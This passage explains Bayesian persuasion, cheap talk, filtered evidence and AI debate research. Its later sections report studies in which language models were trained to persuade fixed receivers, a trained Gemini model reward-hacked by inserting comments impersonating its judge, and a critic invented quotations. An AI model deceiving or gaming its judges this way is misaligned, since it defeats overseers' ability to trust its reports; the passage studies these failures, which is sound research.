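The sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model could choose which researchers to fund, but not how they worked. A sender who designs the study has more control. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much such a sender can influence a receiver who knows the sender's goal and the study's exact design, sees the result and reasons perfectly.

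### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3.

The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. In the model, these choices determine the probability of each result if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent. The judge knows these probabilities, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

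Suppose there are 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits them all. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. He gets more convictions with an investigation that accuses all 30 guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which turns prior odds of guilt of 3 to 7 into even odds, so she convicts all 60 of the accused. She does this although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could.

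No other design gets the prosecutor more convictions. The judge convicts only if at least half of the defendants with the same result are guilty, so 30 guilty defendants allow at most 60 convictions.

When this judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If the investigation sometimes cleared a guilty person, the prosecutor could redesign it to accuse that person, which would add a conviction and make the other accusations more credible. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If an accusation left her any surer of guilt, the prosecutor could accuse a few more innocent people and still get every conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold much more widely. For example, a car salesman may do well to tell some customers that a car is not for them, because this makes his advice to the others more credible, ideally just credible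 enough that they buy.

### Finding the best design

Conservation of expected evidence requires the judge's posteriors to average 0.3, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on the sender. If he writes down any set of posteriors, with a probability for each, and they average to the prior, then some investigation will produce them. To find it, he runs Bayes' rule backwards:

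P(result | state) = P(state | result) × P(result) / P(state)

For an accusation, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if he is innocent, as before. In each state, the probabilities of the results add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior.

The sender can therefore choose the best distribution of posteriors first, before considering subpoenas or forensic tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow do this with a diagram that plots the prosecutor's payoff against the probability the judge assigns to guilt. The prosecutor gets 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits. His payoff is 0 when the probability is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward.

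A string pulled tight over the top of this curve would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step at 0.5, then run level. The string traces the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff curve. Its height at the prior is the best payoff the sender can get. At the prior of 0.3, the height is 0.6, and the straight segment above that point runs from 0 to 0.5, the two posteriors he should aim for.

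The diagram works because an investigation with two possible results gives the sender an average of two payoffs. That average is the height, at the prior, of a straight line between the corresponding points on the payoff curve. The concave closure shows the greatest height any such line can reach at the prior. For this prosecutor it is twice the prior up to 0.5, so he could get 20 per cent of defendants convicted if the prior were 0.1 and 90 per cent if it were 0.45.

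Other payoff curves lead to other designs. If the curve is already concave, the string lies along it and the sender does best to reveal nothing. If it is convex, he does best to reveal everything. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician, who will set a policy equal to her expectation of the socially best policy ω. The lobbyist would prefer the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is an extreme position and α measures how much his preference depends on the facts. The only part of his expected payoff that the study can affect is proportional to

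(2α − 1) × (expected ω)²

This is convex if α is above 1/2, so he should commission a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, he should commission none. How extreme ω* is makes no difference, because his average loss from it is the same whatever the study shows.

This lobbyist never gains from a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where slanted studies do benefit their sponsors, the intended audience may not be fully rational, the sponsor may be able to distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

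### How much the judge loses

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and reaches the correct verdict for 70 of every 100 defendants. With the prosecutor's best design, she acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is again correct in 70 cases. The investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. She considers these errors equally bad, so she does as well by following the investigation as by ignoring it.

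A judge who takes every accusation as proof of guilt will do much worse. The prosecutor no longer has any reason to clear anyone, so he can choose an investigation that accuses all 100 defendants. She convicts them all, although only 30 are guilty.

A judge can also make a smaller mistake about the design. Suppose the prosecutor announces the 3/7 design but secretly repeats the investigation independently for everyone it clears. If the repeat produces an accusation, he reports only the second result. An innocent person now escapes accusation only by being cleared twice, so the chance of being accused is 1 − (4/7)², or 0.67, and the prosecutor accuses about 47 innocent people instead of 30.

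| What the prosecutor does | What the judge believes about an accusation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates nothing | There are none | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth every time | It proves guilt | 30 | 100 |
| Accuses the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | It makes guilt 50% probable | 60 | 70 |
| The same, with a secret second attempt | It makes guilt 50% probable | 77 | 53 |
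| Accuses everyone | It proves guilt | 100 | 30 |

The judge does worse than she would with no investigation only in the bottom two rows, where she is wrong about the design. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the more general point that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, those receivers are probably not fully rational.

The judge could detect the secret second attempt by keeping a record of her posteriors. If she assigns a probability of guilt of 0.5 to 77 defendants and zero to the other 23, her average posterior is about 0.39, but her prior was 0.3. Conservation of expected evidence rules out such a gap over many cases, so either her prior or her idea of the design must be wrong. She cannot run this check if she sees only one defendant.

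The judge can also do better by being harder to convince. If she could bind herself to convict only when guilt is at least 90 per cent probable, the prosecutor could accuse only one innocent person for every nine guilty ones, or about 3 innocent people in all, and she would judge about 97 defendants correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can commit herself like this can get full disclosure by threatening to take the sender's least favourite action whenever she has any doubt. The judge has to bind herself in advance, because otherwise she will want to convict when an accusation makes guilt 60 per cent probable.

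A little independent evidence helps the judge even without such a promise. Suppose she has a witness of her own who is right two times out of three. His word alone would never lead her to convict, because even if he says "guilty" the odds of guilt rise only from 3/7 to 6/7. But if an accusation leaves her undecided, she will now acquit whenever he says "innocent". The prosecutor's best response is to accuse 15 innocent people instead of 30, so that guilt is 2/3 probable after an accusation and still 1/2 probable if the witness disagrees. This halves the number of wrongful convictions, even though the witness's testimony never changes a verdict. The judge now convicts 45 defendants and is right about 85 of the 100.

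### If the sender cannot commit

The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before he knows what it will show, and then report the result. Suppose instead that he privately knows whether each defendant is guilty and can say whatever he likes, without evidence or any penalty for lying. Economists call this cheap talk; Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. If some statement led the judge to convict, he would make it about every defendant, so she would learn nothing from it and acquit. Because he can no longer commit to an investigation and to reporting its result, his conviction rate falls from 60 per cent to zero.

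Cheap talk can convey something if the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million dollars, and an adviser who knows the right figure would like the manager to spend 0.1 million more than that. If she believed whatever figure he named, he would overstate the right one by 0.1 million, so he cannot credibly name an exact figure. But he can credibly say whether the right figure is above or below 0.3 million. She then spends the middle of the range he indicates, which is 0.65 million if he says above and 0.15 million if he says below. If the right figure is exactly 0.3 million, he would like her to spend 0.4 million, which is equally far from both amounts. He therefore has no reason to lie when the right figure is higher or lower. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, he cannot credibly divide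 the range any more finely.

Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker one is enough. The prosecutor may hide results, as long as he cannot forge them and the judge knows which investigation he ran. She then knows that he has a result, so if he hides it she will infer that it hurts his case, and he gains nothing by staying silent. He also would not want to investigate further after an optimal investigation. The people it cleared are certainly innocent, and the judge already convicts the others, so more evidence could only reduce the number of convictions.

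Some institutions come close to meeting the assumption. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A school commits to a design by adopting a grading policy, and a drinks company does so by running a taste test in public.

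The model's result is also an upper limit for senders who cannot commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender cannot gain more in any other communication game with the same rational receiver, so this prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions in 100, however he argues. Without commitment he may get fewer, although the senders that Ali and colleagues studied can do almost as well as if they could commit.

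### If the two sides start from different priors

So far the prosecutor and the judge have shared a prior of 0.3. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider people whose priors differ. Roughly, each expects a more informative investigation to bring the other's posterior closer, on average, to his own prior.

Suppose the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and the prosecutor's is 0.6. If the investigation always reveals the truth, he expects her posterior to average 0.6, because he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will convince her of guilt. With the 3/7 design, he expects an accusation 77 per cent of the time and an average posterior of 0.39. The judge expects her posterior to average 0.3 in both cases. Conservation of expected evidence applies to a person's expectations about her own beliefs, so someone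 with a different prior can expect her average posterior to differ from her prior.

Two people who disagree may therefore both welcome a thorough investigation, each confident that it will persuade the other. This prosecutor might not welcome one, because he wants convictions rather than agreement. He expects 77 per cent of defendants to be convicted under the 3/7 design, compared with 60 per cent if the investigation reveals the truth.

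### A second sender

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants an acquittal and can also commission any investigation. If he were the only sender, he would investigate nothing, since the judge acquits by default. When he and the prosecutor both choose investigations, and neither chooses at random, the judge learns the truth about every defendant in the only equilibrium.

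To see why, suppose the prosecutor uses the 3/7 design, so that the judge convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The defence could commission a further test that proves the guilt of just one of them. Of the remaining 59, only 29 are guilty, slightly under half, so she acquits them all. The prosecutor would then want to add a test of his own. As long as she has any doubt, the prosecutor can gain by revealing more if her probability of guilt is below 0.5, and the defence can if it is 0.5 or above. Neither side can take back what the other has revealed, so the process can stop only when she is certain.

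The diagram gives the same answer. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that a posterior can occur in equilibrium only if every sender's payoff curve touches its own concave closure there. The prosecutor's curve touches at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and the defence attorney's touches everywhere below 0.5 and at 1, so the only posteriors that can occur are 0 and 1.

More generally, they find that the receiver tends to learn more when competition increases, whether through more senders, more opposed interests or the prevention of collusion. A shared interest weakens this result, as it does when opponents can only withhold evidence. In one of their examples, the judge at a terrorist's trial does not know whether the CIA obtained his confession legally or by torture. The attorneys want opposite verdicts, but both also want to keep terrorist organisations from learning about the CIA's methods. If they care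 enough about this, the judge may be left assigning a probability of 1/4 or 3/4 to torture, and if they care even more, neither attorney reveals anything.

The result also requires that investigations be free, that each sender be able to choose any investigation, including one whose errors match his opponent's, and that the receiver be able to process everything without effort. If processing took effort, a sender could bury the other side's evidence under useless material. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, conclude that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on which investigations are available to each sender. Even when all three conditions hold, competing senders can reveal a different fact from the one they would reveal if they cooperated, and it may be less useful to the receiver.

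Wu and Ye tested both versions in a laboratory experiment, reported in a paper whose title also begins *Competition in Persuasion*. Single senders used a noisy investigation, and receivers followed its recommendations, which strongly supports the original model. When two opposing senders acted one after the other in public, they revealed more in total than a single sender did.

### Language models as senders

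Economists can solve the prosecutor's problem by hand because it has two states and two verdicts. Real persuasion uses language, and since 2025 several groups have used language models to look for good verbal strategies.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play both sides of three standard games. In one, a professor writes references for students, and a third of the students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. The employer is then just willing to hire anyone the professor recommends, and hires two thirds of the students.

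Li and colleagues searched for the best instructions to give the models, for example about the tone of a letter, without retraining them. In each round, their program estimated how well each sender instruction did against each receiver instruction and computed an equilibrium. A language model then proposed a better instruction for each side, and the program stopped when neither side could improve. To imitate commitment, they copied the key parts of the sender's instructions into the receiver's prompt.

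When they forced every letter to count as either a recommendation or a refusal, the search came close to the known solutions. They also tried a version with several rounds, in which the receiver could see what had happened in earlier ones. The sender's rate of deception rose and fell several times, then settled at a fairly low level, apparently because receivers retaliated by ignoring its messages. But in the one-round games, removing the sender's instructions from the receiver's prompt barely changed how often the sender lied. Li and colleagues suggest that a concern for reputation may have replaced commitment. It is also possible that the receiver was making little use of those instructions.

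*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the commitment assumption and has the sender describe its own honesty in the conversation. A car dealer might say that if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80 per cent chance that he is lying. The buyer can use this number in Bayes' rule, and the dealer may even do the calculation for her. In one setting, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded its listeners 98 per cent of the time with this method and 58 per cent of the time with a simple appeal. Fine-tuning a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on about 1,700 successful conversations raised its success rate from 51 to 95 per cent.

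These listeners were probably too trusting. Nothing commits the dealer to his 80 per cent, so the figure is cheap talk too, and in this method the sender picks whatever figure persuades best. A buyer who accepts it lets him choose how much she discounts what he says. The success rate also measures how often listeners accept, not whether they were right to. In the prosecutor's case, any conviction rate above 60 per cent would prove that the judge had misread the design. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of talk as a separate tool called framing, which covers words that describe the sender, the design or the result.

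Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, directly trained a sender to move a receiver towards endorsing a claim from a debate. The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and its support for the claim was measured on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Of the untrained senders, DeepSeek-R1 did best, raising the receiver's support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds.

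They then trained a smaller Llama model by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples, rewarding it for how far the receiver moved. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The training also helped against receivers the model had not trained with, raising the gain from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to about 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B. Cheng and You take this as evidence that the sender had not merely learned to exploit one receiver.

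The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. A single message from the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points and the Llama receiver by almost nothing. Cheng and You checked the Llama receiver's behaviour by having 45 people review 149 conversations, and found its changes of opinion mostly reasonable in direction and size. But a change can look reasonable as a response to one message and still be too large given that the sender always argues for the claim. If a rational receiver has a well-calibrated prior and its stance rises in proportion to the probability it assigns to the claim, its average movement over many claims should be about zero. Because there are only seven possible stances, its average could still move somewhat, as the judge's conviction rate does, but the gains alone do not show how much of the movement was justified.

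Training the sender against a receiver that never changes makes this problem worse. Cheng and You's receiver is given the message but not the sender's policy, and its parameters stay fixed while the sender learns. Suppose we trained the prosecutor this way, starting from the 3/7 design, against a judge who always takes an accusation to mean that guilt is 50 per cent probable. Each additional innocent person he accused would earn him another conviction, so training would push him towards accusing everyone. The judge would then convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 were guilty. If she instead updated her beliefs as his policy changed, she would acquit everyone once he accused more than 3/7 of the innocent, and his reward would drop to zero.

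A sender can therefore score highly against a fixed receiver through better information or by better exploiting a receiver that misreads it. Success against other fixed receivers does not show which happened, since they may misread the sender in the same way. An experimenter could distinguish the two by using questions with known answers and recording how often the receiver is right, or by letting the receiver learn as well. An experimenter who wants to predict how people would respond also needs a simulated receiver that makes human mistakes, which is the goal of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026).

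## Selected arguments and the limits of computation

The language models in those experiments persuaded mostly by arguing. An argument, unlike a fact such as the blue stamp, need not give the listener new data about the box. It can show her what follows from things she already accepts. Real listeners need this help because they have not worked out most of what their beliefs imply, as a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have.

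A valid proof is as good from a hired advocate as from anyone else. If an advocate claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime and gives the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, the listener can check the claim by multiplying them. But most arguments have steps that are only plausible, and a listener who finds no flaw may have missed one. She therefore has to treat a convincing argument as testimony and ask how often she would hear one if the claim were false.

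Suppose a skilled advocate can find an argument that a listener cannot refute for 95 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones. If he presents such an argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and a listener who started at even odds should raise her probability that the claim is true to 54 per cent. If he tries and fails to find one, the ratio is 0.05/0.20, or 1/4, and she should instead lower her probability to 20 per cent.

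Valid proofs can mislead her too, though not about the statements they prove.

### The trollable mathematician

Suppose a mathematician is undecided about a conjecture A, and someone shows her a proof that A implies B. She can now rule out the case in which A is true and B is false. If she updates only on the theorem, then

new odds of A = old odds of A × P(B | A)

If someone thought B no more than 50 per cent likely given A, learning that A implies B lowers her odds on A by at least half. Abram Demski gives a real example in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018). The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning this may make someone doubt the axiom.

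A "troll" in Demski's sense does this on purpose. He picks a B that is a theorem, though she doesn't know it yet, so "A implies B" is true whether or not A is. Ten such proofs can lower her probability for A from one half to below one in a thousand. He can raise it again with proofs that various unlikely statements imply A. He never says anything false, and he can continue as long as A is neither proved nor refuted.

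He cannot run out of suitable theorems if a program can calculate her probabilities. If she already gave every theorem more than an even chance, she would give every refutable sentence less than an even chance, and the program could tell theorems from refutable sentences. But no program can answer "provable" or "refutable" about every sentence of arithmetic and be right about all the theorems and all the refutable sentences. Any such program would fail on the sentence "the program will answer 'refutable' about this sentence". If the program answers "refutable", arithmetic can prove the sentence by following the program's steps, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "provable", arithmetic can refute the sentence in the same way, so that answer is wrong too.

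When Demski discussed this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), someone objected that the mathematician was ignoring her source, and that she should hardly react to proofs that count against A if she expects the troll to show her only those. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski found that this suggestion fails even against a very simple troll who goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in order and proves that A implies each one.

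Her odds on A after n proofs are her original odds multiplied by the probability, given A, of all n statements together. These odds can stay above some positive level forever only if she gives a positive probability to A and every theorem of arithmetic being true together. A random computation based on her beliefs would then have some chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. Her odds therefore go to zero, even if she has much more computing power than the troll. She is safe only if she proves the theorems before he shows them to her, without letting him influence which ones she tries.

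Demski was less concerned about real trolls than about a mathematician who works alone. The mathematician also sees theorems in some order, and an unlucky order could mislead her as badly as a troll could.

### A prior that nobody can troll

Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The mathematician imagines that Nature draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a nonzero probability. Nature discards any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones in propositional logic. The mathematician's probability for a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. When someone proves a sentence to her, she updates on its having come next, so she takes into account that it was reported as well as that it is true.

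As long as neither S nor its negation follows from what she has seen, either could be the next sentence drawn. Her probability for S therefore stays within fixed limits, whatever order the proofs come in:

μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not S)

Her beliefs also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order.

Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version, pointed out two weaknesses. First, the values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1 per cent or more, and the limits do not stop a troll from pushing the probability of any other sentence below 1 per cent. Second, the mathematician never learns anything about her source. After a thousand proofs chosen to count against A, she still expects the next sentence to be a random draw from μ. She avoids the worst manipulation by always assuming the same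 selection rule.

### Demski's result on filtered evidence

A better listener would learn the selection rule from what the speaker says. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), argues that no Bayesian listener can do this in full generality. He imagines her hearing a series of statements, and asks whether she can meet four conditions:

- **A rich hypothesis space.** For any set of statements that a program could list, she gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
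- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** She distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X", and is certain of X once he has claimed it. He may filter the evidence but not falsify it.
- **Minimal consistency.** Her probabilities for X and for its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program can calculate her probabilities.

Demski argues that she cannot meet all four. He keeps the argument informal and labels the claim a theorem or conjecture. It runs as follows:

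1. A simple program can list every theorem of arithmetic by checking all possible proofs in order of length. The speaker runs it and reads out the results.
2. The listener gave this hypothesis some probability at the start. Its predictions keep coming true, so after finitely many statements her confidence in it can pass 1/2. Say it reaches 0.6.
3. On this hypothesis he will eventually read out every theorem. For any theorem T, she must therefore give a probability of at least 0.6 to his claiming T at some point.
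4. She believes he is honest, so T itself must have a probability of at least 0.6, even if nobody has proved it yet.
5. By minimal consistency, the negation of T has a probability of at most 0.4.
6. Her probabilities therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. A program can calculate them, but no program can make that separation.

Once the listener has guessed which program the speaker is running, she can run it herself and predict his next statement. But she can't work out in general whether he will ever make a given statement. This wouldn't matter if she only had to predict his statements one at a time, but because she trusts him, a theorem he won't reach for a million years has to affect what she believes today.

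### Objections to the result

Nobody is certain that a speaker is honest, and the proof doesn't require certainty. If she thinks his claims are only 90 per cent reliable, step 4 gives T a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is above one half. The argument works at any reliability above 50 per cent, as long as her confidence in the program can rise high enough.

A more serious complaint is that real salesmen do not recite theorems, and Demski admitted that he had no practical case in which Bayes' rule fails. A reply, *The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News*, offers one. Two camps of news sources report filtered versions of the same events, and each camp includes some reliable sources. A reader who accepts one camp's view of the world will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. She therefore needs to know which sources are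 reliable to work out what happened, but judging their reliability requires knowing what happened. The difficulty is familiar, but the reply contains no proof, and one commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network. Another suggested reading the court rulings and bills that the news is about, which frees a reader who can do so from relying on either camp.

In the comments on Demski's essay, one reader doubted that the result was about filtered evidence. He thought the problem came from assuming that the listener can reason now about everything an endless program will ever output, and that it would arise whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski answered that Bayesian belief requires this assumption, because a hypothesis implies all its consequences at once. The reader then suggested that the listener cannot update perfectly on the speaker's having said X because she cannot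 know why he said it. Knowing why could, in the worst case, require knowing everything he will ever say.

Demski largely conceded. He had framed the result around filtered evidence because he thought of it while thinking about that subject. He said that, as research, it would be better presented as a negative result about extending Eisenstat's prior to learn richer patterns. He still thought it was a problem for orthodox Bayesians, who tell people to update on the report as if they could always do so. His view seems fair, because the result rules out a perfect general method but doesn't affect the calculations for coins and certificates, where the speaker has only a few things he might say.

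Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, avoids the problem because it is not Bayesian in this sense. It treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. When a theorem prover announces a proof, the price of the proved sentence moves to $1. The algorithm does not explicitly model why the prover announced that particular theorem. But if the prover's choices follow a pattern that helps predict other sentences, trading programs can profit from the pattern, and prices will come to reflect it. Prices converge in the long run, so a troll cannot move them up and down forever. However, the algorithm can be confident in a hypothesis before its prices reflect all the hypothesis's consequences, and until they do, a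 well-chosen series of proofs can still mislead it.

### Refusing to be moved

People face a similar problem with much less computing power. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) recalls a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought they should accept the conclusion of a valid argument, however inconvenient. Alexander defends the applicants. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets, and found him convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to them. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in such fields, and that he should keep his earlier opinion even when he could not answer the argument against it.

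This policy is correct if false claims come with unanswerable arguments as often as true ones do, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. The ratio is probably close to 1 for most people reading about ancient astronomy. It can be very far from 1 in mathematics or engineering, where a competent reader can check the steps, and Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on some subjects. A person who applied the policy to everything would be stuck with whatever she believed first, and she may well have got those beliefs from selected arguments too.

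She could defer to the people who have studied the arguments longest, but they are also a selected group. The economist Philip Trammell describes how this happens with unusual claims, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it weak lose interest. The others raise their objections and hear a second round, and again some leave. Even if the claim is false, most of those left after several rounds will believe it.

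Suppose a case has ten steps, each step convinces a random 80 per cent of the people who hear it, and people stop at the first step they reject. Of 1,000 people who start, about 134 reach the last step and about 107 accept it. A survey of everyone who has heard the whole case will therefore find that 80 per cent are believers. But if all 1,000 people had to hear every step, only about 107 would accept all ten. The believers can also answer any critic by pointing out that four out of five people who heard the step she rejects accepted it. Their confidence is understandable, but they would see the same thing if the claim were true and the case for it were just long.

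The share of experts who believe a claim is weak evidence for it when people became experts because they found it convincing. One commenter noted that a movement whose early argument is worse may face fewer objections to its later arguments, because the people likely to object have already left. Asking randomly chosen people to study the whole case would remove this selection, but they could still judge the case incorrectly.

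### Debate between AI systems

A listener who cannot survey the arguments herself might get help from someone who can. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a judge, who could be a person or a weaker AI model. When opponents report facts, they help the judge because each proves what the other has hidden. When they make arguments, they can also reduce the amount she has to check. If one debater presents a thousand-line proof with a mistake in line 612, she would probably miss it on her own, but the other debater can direct her to that line.

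*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that, under idealised assumptions, debate has equilibria that favour the truth, even when the honest debater faces a much stronger opponent. One of these assumptions is that the judge can recognise a flaw when someone points it out. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how well real judges do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was right half the time. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while the single copy left it at about 60 per cent. The single copy did the most damage when it argued against a judge's correct initial answer, which only about half of those judges kept.

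In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain from debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half of their participants start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, and a single adviser again did not help.

Debaters may also win for reasons other than being right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.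 Liu and colleagues used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulating side and none away from it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ordinary rhetoric, but a reasonable estimate for a debater who tests manipulations beforehand, as training would in effect do.

AI judges benefited less consistently. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps in some cases but not others. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Adding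 the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present, often treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. A judge who does that is relying on a report instead of checking an argument, so she has to know how far to trust the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present theirs as a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals.

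Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters learn whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model, which was kept fixed, as the judge. With no opponent, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it, and was doing so almost every time by 60 per cent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic, whose reward rose whenever the judge rejected an answer, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy with the critic was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 when they rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

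An opponent can therefore reduce the problem that arises when a sender is trained against a fixed receiver, but the opponent, here a critic, is a sender too. In early trials the critic won nearly every debate with very long critiques, because the judge mistook length for quality, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They think a trained debater will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply made the judge more accurate, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

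## How much to discount when the selection rule is unknown

Researchers who train a debater know what they rewarded it for, but most receivers know much less about why a report reached them. They can still use Bayes' rule if they can list the selection rules the sender might be following and estimate roughly how likely each one is.

### Averaging over the possible rules

For a report R and a hypothesis H, the receiver adds up

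P(R | H) = P(rule 1 | H) × P(R | H, rule 1) + P(rule 2 | H) × P(R | H, rule 2) + …

She does the same sum assuming H is false, then divides the first total by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

In the coin example, hearing that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads should leave the receiver at 0.89 if the speaker fixed the positions in advance, 0.06 if he lists every head, and 0.59 if he is the salesman, who names three heads whenever he can. Suppose she doesn't know which speaker she has met and gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose also that the first speaker picked his positions at random. The table shows how likely each speaker is to produce this sentence, with every probability multiplied by 120, the number of possible sets of three positions. This factor cancels.

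| Speaker | If the coin favours heads | If it favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the positions in advance | 0.296 | 0.037 |
| Lists every head | 0.016 | 0.260 |
| Names three heads if he can | 0.997 | 0.701 |
| Average | 0.436 | 0.333 |

The ratio of the averages is 1.31, so her probability should be 0.57. This is close to the answer for the salesman because he makes such reports far more often than the others do, so after hearing one she should think it 74 per cent likely that she is talking to him.

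The formula uses P(rule | H) rather than P(rule) because the sender's choice of rule may depend on the truth. Suppose the speaker owns the coin and knows which way it leans. He either fixes the positions in advance or behaves like the salesman. If owners of both kinds of coin are equally likely to do either, the ratio is 1.75. But an owner whose coin favours heads takes less risk by fixing the positions. If three quarters of those owners do so, and only a quarter of the owners whose coins favour tails, the ratio falls to 0.88. The three heads are then slight evidence that the coin favours tails, because they suggest that the speaker is behaving like the salesman, and most owners who do that have coins that favour tails.

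### The most that one report can prove

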